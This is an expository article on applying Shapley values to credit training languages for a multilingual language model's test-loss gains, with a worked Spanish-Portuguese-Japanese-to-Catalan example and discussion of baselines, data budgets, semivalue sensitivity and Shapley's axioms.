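# Shapley Values for Dividing Multilingual Training Gains Among Languages

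## How the Shapley value divides a training gain among languages

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group achieves together among its members. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, in the field of cooperative game theory. In the past few years, researchers have applied it to the languages in a language model's training text. A model trained on Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese will usually improve at Catalan too, even if none of the text was Catalan. The Shapley value assigns each of the three training languages a share of that improvement.

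### Training on several languages at once

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over billions or trillions of tokens of text. Developers track progress with the test loss, which they compute on text kept out of training. The test loss is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat, and lower is better.

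A loss in nats is easier to picture as a probability. At a loss of 3 nats, the model gives the right token a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean) of e⁻³, or about 5%. Lowering the loss by 0.78 nats multiplies that probability by e^0.78, a little under 2.2, whatever the starting loss. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and got an English loss of about 2.68, or a typical probability of roughly 7%.

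A developer training a model on several languages fixes a total number of tokens and decides what fraction to take from each language. That fraction is the language's mixture ratio. With a budget of 100 billion tokens and a ratio of 0.05 for Finnish, the model trains on 5 billion Finnish tokens. Real mixtures tend to be lopsided. *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten languages, compares several mixtures, including one that follows Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. In that mixture, English has a ratio of 61.4% and Standard Malay 0.1%. According to *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), only 8% of the tokens used to train Llama 3, Meta's open model family, were non-English.

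Tokens are not quite comparable across languages. The Finnish text that Cao and colleagues use takes up a third less disk space than their Korean text (143 against 213 gigabytes) but contains more tokens (54 billion against 52 billion), which they attribute to their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. For the same reason, losses per token in Finnish and Korean are not quite comparable, and Longpre and colleagues score their models with a version of the loss that doesn't depend on the vocabulary. Within a single test language, the losses of different models are comparable because every model is tested on the same text, split into the same tokens.

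### Transfer and interference

Training on text in one language can lower a model's loss in another, which is called cross-lingual transfer. It can also harm the other language, which is called interference. Longpre and colleagues measured both by training one model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone and noting its loss. They then trained a second model on an even mix of the target language and a source language, and counted how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss. If it needed 84 billion, half of them in the target language, the source text neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. The score would be +0.5 at 63 billion tokens and −0.5 at 105 billion.

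The paper runs this test on 80 pairs of languages with 2-billion-parameter models and estimates the rest of a 38-by-38 grid from other training signals. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese help each other noticeably, as do Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay. English is among the five most helpful sources for 19 of 30 targets. Urdu and Pashto show significant negative transfer with every other language in the grid. Shared script matters more than shared ancestry. On the paper's normalized scale, the mean score is −0.23 for pairs that use the same writing system and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Over all pairs, how much language A helps language B has almost no correlation with how much B helps A (r = −0.11), although closely related pairs such as French and Spanish are fairly even.

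Family membership is therefore at best a rough guide to transfer between languages. An earlier scaling law for multilingual models (a formula that predicts loss from model size, data size and mixture) assumed that transfer stops at the border of the language family. Cao and colleagues trained a 684-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, half of them Chinese, 49.5% Spanish and 0.5% Japanese, and then trained another with the Spanish and Japanese ratios exchanged. The three languages belong to different families, so under that assumption the exchange should not have changed the loss on Chinese. Instead, the loss on Chinese was much lower with the larger share of Japanese. They attribute this to the many words that Chinese and Japanese have in common.

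Interference is harder to identify, because some of what looks like interference is only displacement. When the total budget is fixed, each extra English token replaces a token of another language. Foroutan and colleagues separated the two effects using 1.1-billion-parameter models and 30 languages. In one set of runs, they held the total at 100 billion tokens and raised the share of English. The loss on the other languages stayed roughly level until English reached about 40%, then got worse. In another set, they kept 90 billion non-English tokens in every run and added English, up to a total of 225 billion tokens. The other languages were barely harmed, even with English at 60%. At that scale, then, most of the apparent harm from English came from having fewer tokens in the other languages.

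The same distinction helps with a current disagreement over the "curse of multilinguality", the claim that a model of limited size gets worse at each language as developers add more of them. Longpre and colleagues find a mild curse, in which quadrupling the number of languages without loss in any of them takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens. But they sample all languages evenly, so under a fixed budget each language gets less text as more are added. Foroutan and colleagues instead held English at 40 billion tokens while increasing the number of other languages from 25 to 400. With the other languages in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 at both 25 and 400. When they sampled rare languages more heavily, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707. They attribute the harm that does occur to finite model capacity and noisy text in low-resource languages, not to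 the number of languages itself.

A lower loss in a language does not mean that the model can use, in that language, facts it learned from text in other languages. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced random words in the pretraining text with their counterparts in other languages, which should push a model towards shared representations. With swaps in as many as 60% of the documents and as many as half the words, the score for knowledge that generalized across languages ranged from −1.2% to 2.2%, compared with 0.9% without swaps. When the payoff is a fall in loss, the Shapley value divides an improvement in predicting text, which need not come with knowledge shared across languages.

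### The question of credit

Foroutan and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows why assigning credit is a problem. They trained models on groups of Slavic and Cyrillic-script languages, most of them short of data, together with a "pivot", a language with plenty of text that may help the others. The pivot was English, Russian, or an even mix of both. English and Russian did about equally well when the pivot made up at most half of the tokens, and Russian did slightly better above 60%. The mix gave the lowest loss. Since both languages help, and help more together, it is unclear how much of the gain is due to English.

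Dividing a training gain among languages could help a developer with a fixed budget decide which text to buy more of, and could show a community that supplies text in its language what that text contributed. But a trained model holds no record of what it learned from each language, and a gain that several languages produce jointly has no natural division, so dividing it requires a rule.

Shapley's rule requires the results of more than one training run. Suppose that, for a given target language, someone has trained a separate model on every possible set of the training languages. In game theory terms, the training languages are the players and any set of them is a coalition. The payoff v(S) of a coalition S is the fall in test loss on the target language from training on only the languages in S. The fall is measured from a baseline, the test loss of the empty coalition, so v(∅) = 0. The payoffs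 depend on the choice of baseline and on how many tokens each model trains on, but here we take them as given.

When language i joins a coalition S that lacks it, the payoff changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This is the marginal contribution of i to S, and it depends on the company. Portuguese may add a lot to Japanese and little to Spanish. The Shapley value of i is the average of its marginal contributions over all the orders in which the K players could join one after another:

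$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\Big]$$

Here π runs over all K! orders, and P with indices i and π is the set of languages that come before i in π. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the same quantity as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Many orders put the same languages in front of i, though, only in a different sequence, and then the marginal contribution is the same. If S is the set in front, its members can line up in |S|! ways, and the K − |S| − 1 languages that come after i can line up in (K − |S| − 1)! ways. Collecting equal terms gives the second form, a weighted sum over coalitions, which is the one that Cao and colleagues use:

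$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\mathcal{K}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big]$$

where 𝒦 is the set of all K training languages. The weights look arbitrary until one rewrites them. Parvez and Chang (2021), in *Evaluating the Values of Sources in Transfer Learning*, write the same weight as 1/K times one over the number of coalitions of size |S| that exclude i. In other words: average the marginal contributions to coalitions of size 0, of size 1, of size 2 and so on, separately, and then take the plain average of those averages. Every coalition size counts equally, however many coalitions there are of that size.

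The "orders" in the formula are used for averaging and are unrelated to the order in which a model sees its training text. The model for Spanish plus Portuguese trains on both languages throughout. Foroutan and colleagues studied actual training order by comparing four schedules, some of which introduced English or a few large languages first. The average loss on the remaining non-English languages converged to about the same value in all four.

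The Shapley value averages in this way because no other rule satisfies all four of Shapley's axioms. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, a survey by Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), credits this theorem to Shapley's 1953 paper.

### An example with Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese

Take an invented case with three training languages, Spanish (es), Portuguese (pt) and Japanese (ja), and Catalan as the target. Three languages form seven coalitions besides the empty one, so the example calls for seven trained models. Suppose that they produce these payoffs:

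| Training languages | Fall in test loss on Catalan (nats) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| es | 0.60 |
| pt | 0.48 |
| ja | 0.12 |
| es + pt | 0.72 |
| es + ja | 0.66 |
| pt + ja | 0.54 |
| es + pt + ja | 0.78 |

As expected from the transfer scores, Spanish and Portuguese, which are closely related to Catalan and share its script, help a good deal. Japanese, which is unrelated and uses a different script, helps a little. The amount to divide is the payoff of all three together, 0.78 nats.

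There are 3! = 6 joining orders. In the order es, pt, ja, Spanish comes first and takes the payoff from 0 to 0.60. Portuguese joins next and raises it from 0.60 to 0.72, a marginal contribution of 0.12, and Japanese adds the last 0.06. If Portuguese comes first instead, its contribution is 0.48 and Spanish adds only 0.24 after it. All six orders:

| Joining order | es | pt | ja |
|---|---|---|---|
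| es, pt, ja | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| es, ja, pt | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| pt, es, ja | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| pt, ja, es | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| ja, es, pt | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| ja, pt, es | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Each row adds up to 0.78 because its three steps go from no languages to all three. The averages therefore also add up to 0.78 (0.41 + 0.29 + 0.08). Spanish gets about 53% of the gain, Portuguese 37% and Japanese 10%.

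The sum over coalitions gives the same result. The marginal contribution of Spanish to the empty coalition is 0.60. Among coalitions of size one, Spanish adds 0.24 to Portuguese and 0.54 to Japanese, an average of 0.39. It adds 0.24 to Portuguese and Japanese together. The average of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.24 is 0.41.

### Why simpler scores do not add up

Seven models is a lot of training for three numbers, and two other scores need fewer models. The first is the payoff from training on each language alone. The second, leave-one-out, scores Spanish, for example, as the payoff from training on all the languages minus the payoff from training on all of them except Spanish.

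| | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Portuguese | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Japanese | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1.20 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

Neither training alone nor leave-one-out divides the 0.78-nat gain exactly. The training-alone scores sum to 1.20, about 1.5 times the gain, while the leave-one-out scores sum to 0.42, which leaves 0.36 unassigned. Training alone scores every language as if it joined first, and leave-one-out scores every language as if it joined last, but in any joining order only one of the three languages can be first and only one can be last.

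The gap comes from substitution. A model could learn from Portuguese text much of what it learns about Catalan from Spanish text, such as the Latin script, shared word stems and similar verb endings. In the invented payoffs, 0.24 of the 0.78 nats come only from Spanish, meaning they vanish without it. Another 0.12 come only from Portuguese and 0.06 only from Japanese. Either Spanish or Portuguese can supply a further 0.30, and any of the three can supply the last 0.06, perhaps through numerals, punctuation and web boilerplate.

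Leave-one-out counts only the parts that a single language can supply. Remove Spanish and the 0.30 that it has in common with Portuguese stays, because Portuguese is still there; remove Portuguese and the same 0.30 stays because of Spanish. So the largest single piece of the gain goes to nobody, and Spanish and Portuguese both look weaker than they are. Training alone makes the opposite mistake and counts the 0.30 twice and the 0.06 three times. The Shapley value splits each shared piece evenly among the languages that could have supplied it. Spanish has 0.24 of its own, half of 0.30 and a third of 0.06, which is 0.41 again. (The account is this tidy because the example contains overlap and nothing else. If two languages helped more together than the sum of what each does alone, there would be a bonus to split in place of an overlap, and the Shapley value would divide that evenly too.)

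Multiplying the scores from training alone by 0.78/1.20 gives 0.39, 0.31 and 0.08, which are close to the Shapley values, but only because of the particular numbers in this example. Scores from training alone contain no information about combinations, so a language whose text helped only in the presence of another would score zero however much it added to the full mixture. Rescaling leave-one-out scores can give even worse results. Suppose that Portuguese were a perfect substitute for Spanish, with a gain of 0.60 from either alone, 0.60 from the two together and 0.66 with Japanese added. Leaving out either Spanish or Portuguese would not reduce the gain, so both would score zero, and after rescaling Japanese would be credited with the entire gain on Catalan.

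In the glove market of Shapley's 1967 paper, some traders each hold a right-hand glove and others a left-hand one, and only a complete pair sells, for a dollar. With two right-hand gloves and one left-hand glove, either owner of a right-hand glove could leave without reducing the total, and under a competitive price the right-hand gloves would be worth nothing. The Shapley value gives each of their owners a sixth of a dollar and the owner of the left-hand glove two thirds. Spanish and Portuguese are roughly like the two right-hand gloves, because either can largely replace the other in training.

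There is some evidence that the difference matters outside invented examples, though it comes from a smaller task than pretraining. Parvez and Chang trained models to tag parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in a language absent from the training data. When they ranked the source languages by how well each did alone, the first choice was good, but adding the second and third lowered accuracy. When they ranked the languages by approximate Shapley values, accuracy kept rising. With Catalan as the target, the sources with the best individual scores gave 90.78% accuracy, the same number of randomly chosen sources gave 91.64%, and the sources with high Shapley values gave 92.08%. The gain was smaller on average across the target languages, where Shapley values gave 83.66%, about half a point more than the 83.15% from individual scores, and random choice gave 83.05%.

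*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) discusses the Shapley value alongside the core, the best known of game theory's other rules for dividing a gain. A division is in the core if no coalition could do better by leaving and keeping its own payoff. No such division exists in the Catalan example, because Spanish would have to receive at least the 0.60 it yields alone and Portuguese at least 0.48, which together exceed the total gain of 0.78. The Shapley value of Spanish, 0.41, is well below what Spanish text achieves alone, and a trader offered those terms would leave. This objection has less force here than in a market because text can't leave the mixture. But it is a reason not to read 0.41 as the effect of training on Spanish, which is 0.60 if there is no other text and 0.24 if Portuguese and Japanese are already in the mixture.

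### Languages as players

The Shapley formula does not restrict what a player can be. Rozemberczki and colleagues list uses in machine learning where the players are a model's input features, single training examples, whole models in an ensemble, or organisations that pool their data. Parvez and Chang were early to use languages as players. Their method, SEAL-Shap, approximates the Shapley value of each source language for a target language with little data. In other experiments, the sources and targets are domains, such as product reviews or news. The payoff is accuracy on a task such as tagging, and the starting point is a BERT model already trained on many languages. The shares therefore divide the credit for only the later, task-specific training.

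Cao and colleagues extended the idea to pretraining. In their "multilingual pretraining game", the players are the languages of the pretraining corpus and the payoff is the fall in test loss on one target language. Each target language has its own game, so the results form a table with a row for every training language and a column for every target. Japanese's share of the gain on Chinese can differ from Chinese's share of the gain on Japanese, which is consistent with the asymmetric transfer that Longpre and colleagues found. The target language is absent from the training text in the Catalan example and in Parvez and Chang's experiments, but in Cao and colleagues' game it is one of the players and usually has the largest share of the gain on its own test text.

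Calculating exact Shapley values requires a separate model for every coalition, or non-empty combination, of languages. Three languages require seven models. The ten languages that Cao and colleagues study would take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 separate pretraining runs, and the 30 source languages that Parvez and Chang had for each tagging target would take more than a billion models. Both groups therefore approximate the values. Parvez and Chang train on samples of the data and on a limited number of coalitions, while Cao and colleagues estimate the shares from the gradients of a single run.

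## Turning a training run into a game: baseline, data budget and target

The Catalan example began with a finished table of payoffs, but in practice someone has to produce that table. The axioms determine how to divide a payoff among the players once every coalition has one, but not what the payoffs should be. Before anyone can calculate a share for Portuguese, they must decide how large a model to train, how many tokens to give the model trained only on Portuguese, which test text to score it on and which baseline loss to measure gains from. Two teams with the same corpora could make different choices, apply Shapley's formula correctly and report different shares for the same language.

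### The multilingual pretraining game

Cao and colleagues make most of these decisions in one definition. A multilingual pretraining game consists of a set 𝒦 of K languages, a model size N, a data size D and an evaluation task with a test text in each language. For any coalition S, one trains a model of size N on text from the languages in S, mixed in equal proportions. Spanish therefore has a mixture ratio of 1 alone, 1/2 with Portuguese, and 1/3 when Japanese is added. The payoff, now written v_j(S), is again the fall in test loss on target language j.

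A rule for assigning credit turns the game into a K-by-K matrix. The entry φ with indices i and j is the contribution of training language i to target j, and each column has to add up to what all the languages achieve together on that target:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\phi_{i,j}=v_j(\mathcal{K})\quad\text{for every target } j$$

This requirement rules out leave-one-out, whose scores left 0.36 of the 0.78 nats unassigned in the Catalan example. The Shapley value meets the requirement in every column.

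Cao and colleagues compute the numbers in the matrix for one model size, 50 million parameters (not counting the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors), and one data size, 50 billion tokens. They test on a 0.1% sample of the corpora, so "Finnish" as a target means Finnish web pages, not novels or exam questions.

The rows need not add up to any particular total, and a plain sum along a row would mean little because losses in different test languages are not quite comparable. A developer who wants a single number for each training language has to weight the test languages, and the choice of weights can change their ranking. Suppose Japanese contributes 0.9 nats to Chinese and 0.2 to Spanish, while English contributes 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, Japanese and English tie at 0.55. Putting 80% of the weight on Chinese puts Japanese ahead by 0.76 to 0.52, while putting 80% on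 Spanish puts English ahead by 0.58 to 0.34.

*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) shows this kind of dependence geometrically. Its players are single training examples, and "utility" is the paper's term for the payoff. It plots each player's value under one payoff against its value under another. Any weighting of the two payoffs is a direction in the plane, and the players' projections onto that direction give their ranking. If the order stays the same as the direction turns, the ranking is robust to the choice of payoff. In the invented case, Japanese is at (0.9, 0.2) and English at (0.5, 0.6), and the order flips as the direction crosses the diagonal.

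### The loss before training

The obvious baseline is the model's loss before any training. Cao and colleagues use it, and they describe the loss of a model without pretraining as the largest possible payoff in an appendix. An untrained model has random weights and gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of about 1/V, so its loss is about ln V. Cao and colleagues' tokenizer has 100,000 tokens, so their models start at a loss of about ln(100,000), or 11.5 nats.

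Real models start close to a uniform prediction over their V tokens, which has a loss of ln V. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) derives an expected initial loss of ln V plus half the variance of the raw scores that the model gives the tokens. With standard modern initialization, the variance term shrinks as models get wider, and it is zero if the output layer starts at zero. In *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026), a small transformer with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens made predictions at its first checkpoint whose entropy was 98.3% of the 9.011 nats of a uniform distribution.

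Cao and colleagues trained a 243-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in equal parts from ten languages, and its loss averaged 2.44 nats over the ten test texts. The payoff of the full set over the untrained baseline is therefore about 9.1 nats per language, compared with 0.78 in the Catalan example. The invented Catalan payoffs are too small for an untrained baseline, but they would suit a reference model that had already learned a good deal about text.

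Suppose we recount them from an untrained model, and that every trained model turns out to be a further 6 nats below the new baseline. Japanese alone now has a payoff of 6.12, Spanish alone 6.60 and all three languages 6.78. The empty coalition still has a payoff of 0. In general, let

$$v'(\varnothing)=0,\qquad v'(S)=v(S)+c\ \text{ for every non-empty } S$$

Take any joining order. If language i joins after at least one other language, the payoffs before and after it joins both contain c, and c cancels out of its marginal contribution. If i joins first, its marginal contribution rises by c, from v({i}) to v({i}) + c. Each language comes first in (K − 1)! of the K! orders, which is a fraction 1/K of them. Averaging over all the orders gives

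$$\phi'_i=\phi_i+\frac{c}{K}$$

With c = 6 and three languages, each value rises by 2. Spanish goes from 0.41 to 2.41, Portuguese from 0.29 to 2.29 and Japanese from 0.08 to 2.08. Their shares of the gain go from 53%, 37% and 10% to about 36%, 34% and 31%. Japanese now seems to account for almost a third of the gain on Catalan, although no model or loss has changed. As c grows, all the shares approach 1/K.

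A constant c is a simplification. A model trained only on Japanese would probably do far worse on Catalan than one trained only on Spanish, and the gap would be wider than in the example. But the mechanism is the same when c varies. The first language to join is credited with the whole drop in loss from random guessing, which is many times larger than anything the later languages add, and each language joins first equally often. If 6 of the 9.1 nats in the ten-language run came from this drop, about two thirds of the payoff would be split equally among the languages, at 0.6 nats each.

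The choice of baseline affects the percentages but not the ranking, since Spanish is 0.33 nats ahead of Japanese under either baseline. Cao and colleagues' normalized value is also unaffected, because it depends only on differences between the values for one target. The baseline matters because it changes the gap between the empty coalition and the rest. Adding a constant to every coalition's value, including the empty one's, would leave the Shapley values unchanged, as Tamine and colleagues note in their own setting.

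Other baselines give shares that are easier to tell apart, and each suits a different question. A developer who already has an English corpus could use a model trained on it as the baseline and divide only the improvement over that model. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) measures a model's loss against the loss one would get from knowing only how often each token occurs. The paper used this adjusted loss to compare models with different vocabularies, because models with larger vocabularies had a higher ordinary loss and yet did better on tasks. The adjusted loss removed the contradiction, and Longpre and colleagues adopted it for their multilingual comparisons. Using token frequencies as the baseline would remove much of the early fall in loss that any text can produce, and the zero point would no longer depend mostly on the tokenizer's vocabulary size (9.0 nats with 8,192 tokens, 11.5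 with 100,000). However, some coalitions could have negative payoffs, since a model trained on Japanese alone might well predict Catalan worse than a table of Catalan token frequencies does.

### Tokens per language or tokens in total

Adding Portuguese to a Spanish training run means either training for longer or using less Spanish text. The smallest example that shows the difference has two languages. Language A is useful for the target and has a payoff of 1.00 alone, while language X is useless and has a payoff of 0.

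Suppose first that each language always adds the same number of tokens. X neither helps nor hurts A, so the payoff of A and X together is 1.00. A's marginal contribution is 1.00 and X's is 0 in either joining order, so their Shapley values are 1 and 0.

If the total number of tokens is fixed and the languages present split it, adding X halves the amount of A text the model sees, and the joint payoff falls to, say, 0.90. A contributes 1.00 if it joins first and 0.90 if it joins second, an average of 0.95. X contributes 0 if it joins first and −0.10 if it joins second, an average of −0.05. X's value is negative because it displaced A text, not because it taught the model anything false.

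Fixing the total number of tokens suits a developer with a limited computing budget, because every Finnish token then replaces a token of something else, and the measured gain includes that loss. Fixing the amount of text per language suits a community that supplies text in its language and wants to know what the text adds when no other data is removed. With fixed amounts, however, a larger coalition also gets a longer training run, so part of the gain credited to a new language comes from training on more tokens.

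A fixed total also requires repeating text for languages with small corpora. Cao and colleagues have 12 billion tokens of Standard Malay and 29 billion of Croatian. If every coalition trains on 50 billion tokens, a model trained only on Malay would go through its text about four times, and repeated text teaches less. The scaling law of Longpre and colleagues discounts each further pass over the same text, and their curves for Hindi and Swahili bend upwards where repetition is severe. The payoff for Malay alone would therefore partly reflect how little Malay text there is. A budget of 5 billion tokens per language would avoid this problem.

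Cao and colleagues describe their game in two ways. They define D as a property of the game, and elsewhere in the paper they calculate a language's token count as its mixture ratio times D. Read literally, this means every coalition trains on D tokens, split among the languages present. In Appendix C.5, however, they write that the definition gives each language an independent and fixed amount of training data, so languages never compete for a budget and a useless one makes a marginal contribution of zero. The two descriptions can agree on the full set, where each of the K languages has D/K tokens, but then they differ for every smaller coalition. With seven languages and a D of 50 billion, the model for Spanish alone would train on 50 billion Spanish tokens under a fixed total, but on about 7.1 billion if each language's fixed amount is D/7.

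They add that all the raw Shapley values in their experiments were positive, and take this as a sign that negative marginal contributions do not arise. This is weak evidence, because a positive average can include negative terms. An untrained baseline also raises every value by c/K, so with c = 6 the values of A and X under a fixed total would be 3.95 and 2.95. X would then appear to contribute substantially to the target, even though it only hurts performance there.

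An added language can also hurt the target when each language's amount of data is fixed. Longpre and colleagues' transfer scores amount to a fixed-amount test, because they allow for the target text that a second language displaces, and Urdu and Pashto still scored negative throughout. To study the number of languages, they instead held the total at 25 billion tokens and compared each multilingual model with a one-language model of the same size. The loss on the target got worse as languages were added, but less so in larger models. If that carries over to coalitions, X's −0.05 would move towards zero as the model grows, and a game played with 50-million-parameter models would overstate the harm of sharing a budget at the sizes people use.

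### Payoffs that agree on the full set

Only the model trained on all the languages is likely to have users. The other models are trained only to calculate the payoffs, and the developer's goal does little to determine how they should be trained or scored. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, work out how much freedom this leaves. A semivalue is a weighted average of a player's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on coalition size. The Shapley value, leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight, are all semivalues. Diehl and Wilson's players are single data points, not languages, and their models are logistic and ridge regressions.

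They define three "ambiguity sets", families of payoff functions among which the learning task gives no reason to choose:

- Payoffs that differ only on small coalitions. An ordinary regression with 100 variables has no unique solution on 80 records, so the analyst has to make up a rule for such cases, perhaps a simpler model or the payoff of the empty set. OpenDataVal, a software package for valuing data, ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default.
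- Payoffs that differ by a strictly increasing transformation of the score. Mean squared error and its square root always pick the same best model, but they space the models differently, and marginal contributions depend on the spacing.
- Payoffs that differ in the price of errors. For a classifier, Diehl and Wilson score the rate of true positives minus p/(1 − p) times the rate of false positives. At p = 0.5 a false positive cancels one true positive, and at p = 0.6 it cancels one and a half.

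They then measured how much each choice changes the values, on three classification and two regression tasks. They varied the size below which a coalition counts as untrained, up to a tenth of the dataset. They also switched the score between squared error and its root, and tried 100 values of p between 0.5 and 0.6 for the penalty for errors. To compare tasks, they scaled the values so that the average data point receives 1. On a credit dataset, changing only the cutoff produced a gap between a point's lowest and highest value of about 5 for the median point and as much as 15 for some. Gains and losses did not cancel out within random groups containing a tenth of the data. Across the tasks and all three choices, a filter that drops the lowest-valued tenth would keep or remove between 2% and 5% of the points depending on the payoff function.

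A dishonest valuator can exploit this with little extra computation. Given a short list of defensible payoffs, the valuator can compute the values under each and keep the payoff that favours a chosen group. The penalty for errors is even easier to manipulate, because a group's total value is linear in p/(1 − p), so its maximum lies at one end of the permitted range and two calculations find it. The number of possible rules for small coalitions can be enormous, but a semivalue is a sum over coalition sizes, so the valuator can pick the most favourable rule for each size separately. Diehl and Wilson prove that in all three cases the extra work grows only polynomially with the size of the dataset, while computing exact Shapley values already takes exponential work. An honest valuator has to choose from the same list of payoffs and has no principle for doing so.

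Languages leave less room for some of this, since a model trained on billions of tokens of one language is well defined, but the same freedoms exist. Weights on target languages act like the penalty for errors. In the invented case, Japanese gets its highest total when Chinese has the most weight the permitted range allows. A team that only builds multilingual models could argue that one-language models are not among its options and give them a payoff of zero. It could also score models by e^(−loss), the typical probability of the right token, instead of the loss. Cao and colleagues' results offer some support for scoring this way. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, the English accuracy of their models rose almost exactly in a straight line with e^(−loss) (R² = 0.996).

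The Catalan example can be run through these choices:

| How the payoff is counted | Spanish | Portuguese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss, original baseline | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Fall in loss, untrained baseline (c = 6) | 36% | 34% | 31% |
| Rise in probability, original baseline | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| Rise in probability, untrained baseline (c = 6) | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| Fall in loss, original baseline, one-language models count as zero | 40% | 32% | 28% |

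Measuring the payoff in probability instead of loss makes almost no difference over a range of 0.78 nats, where the exponential curve is nearly straight. The change matters when the baseline is an untrained model. A fall of 6 nats from 11.5 raises the typical probability of the right token from 0.001% to 0.4%, and the last 0.78 nats more than double that probability, so the probability scale gives more credit to what separates Spanish from Japanese. In the final row, the full payoff is still 0.78 nats, as in the first. Japanese nearly triples its share because the first language to join now gets no credit and the second gets the pair's entire payoff, even when Japanese joins after Spanish.

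The three languages keep the same order in all five rows, but this may not hold in larger games. Tamine and colleagues computed Shapley values for individual training examples on eight datasets, first with accuracy as the payoff and then with the F1 score, another standard measure for classifiers. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. It ranged from 0.95 on one dataset to −0.47 on a credit dataset, where examples ranked high under accuracy tended to rank low under F1.

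Some other semivalues are more stable than Shapley values. On that credit dataset the Banzhaf rankings correlated at 0.87, although on another dataset Banzhaf did worse than Shapley (0.40 against 0.67). Diehl and Wilson also found Banzhaf rankings much more stable than Shapley rankings when the rule for small coalitions changed, because Banzhaf values give small coalitions little weight. Under the other two choices, Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as Shapley rankings. The low weight on small coalitions would also nearly remove the baseline problem for languages. With ten languages and c = 6, a new baseline adds 0.6 nats to each Shapley value but only 6/512, or about 0.01, to each Banzhaf value. Leave-one-out ignores small coalitions and keeps its ranking under any increasing transformation of the score. But neither Banzhaf values nor leave-one-out scores generally add up to the gain,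 and Shapley's rule was chosen because its values do.

Some of these choices are easier to vary than others when a team tests how much its shares depend on them. Exact values for seven languages require 127 trained models. Once those exist, the team can change the baseline or scale by recalculating from the recorded losses, while a new target requires one more test per model. Switching from a fixed data total of D to a fixed D/7 per language requires retraining 126 of the 127 models.

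## The four axioms and why they single out one rule

A team with a finished table of payoffs still needs a reason to divide the last entry by averaging over joining orders. Shapley's argument for this method rests on four axioms, the conditions he thought a division ought to meet, and does not depend on the orders.

### The axioms

Write φ_i(v) for the share of language i when the payoffs are v. A rule has to produce shares for every possible table of payoffs, not only the Catalan one. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, state the four axioms in their usual form:

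- Efficiency: the shares of all K languages add up to v(𝒦), the payoff of the full set.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φ_i(v) = φ_j(v).
- Linearity: for any two tables of payoffs v and w and any numbers α and β, φ_i(αv + βw) = αφ_i(v) + βφ_i(w).
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i, then φ_i(v) = 0.

Efficiency is the economists' term for dividing up the whole gain, and it is unrelated to how much compute the method uses. On Catalan, the shares of Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese must therefore total 0.78 nats.

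Symmetry requires that languages that are interchangeable in every coalition get equal shares. In the earlier case where Portuguese is a perfect substitute for Spanish and the full gain is 0.66, the Shapley value gives them 0.29 each. (Japanese, if it yields 0.12 alone, gets 0.08.) Measured losses almost never tie exactly, so in practice the axiom mainly rules out favouritism. Kwon and Zou (2021) state it this way in *Beta Shapley*, requiring that if the players swap names, their values swap too. A rule that gave English a bonus for its number of speakers, or Finnish a bonus because its text was expensive to collect, would break the axiom.

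Linearity matters because test scores are usually sums. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) point out in *What is your data worth?* that a model's total loss adds up its losses on separate test items, so a training example's value for the whole test set should be the sum of its values for the items. Suppose 70% of the Catalan test tokens come from news and 30% from forums. Spanish's share on the whole test set must then be 0.7 times its share on the news plus 0.3 times its share on the forums. Linearity also lets a developer compute shares separately for each target language and weight them afterwards. It applies to payoffs, not amounts of text, so doubling the Spanish corpus need not double Spanish's share. Linearity doesn't help when a team replaces the loss with e^(−loss), which is not a weighted sum of losses, so the team has to recompute the shares.

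A null player is a language whose text never changes the loss on the target, whatever else is in the mixture. How common null players are depends on the design of the game. The useless language X from the data-budget example is a null player when each language brings its own fixed amount of text, but not when the total amount of text is fixed. Hardly any language is a null player when the baseline is untrained.

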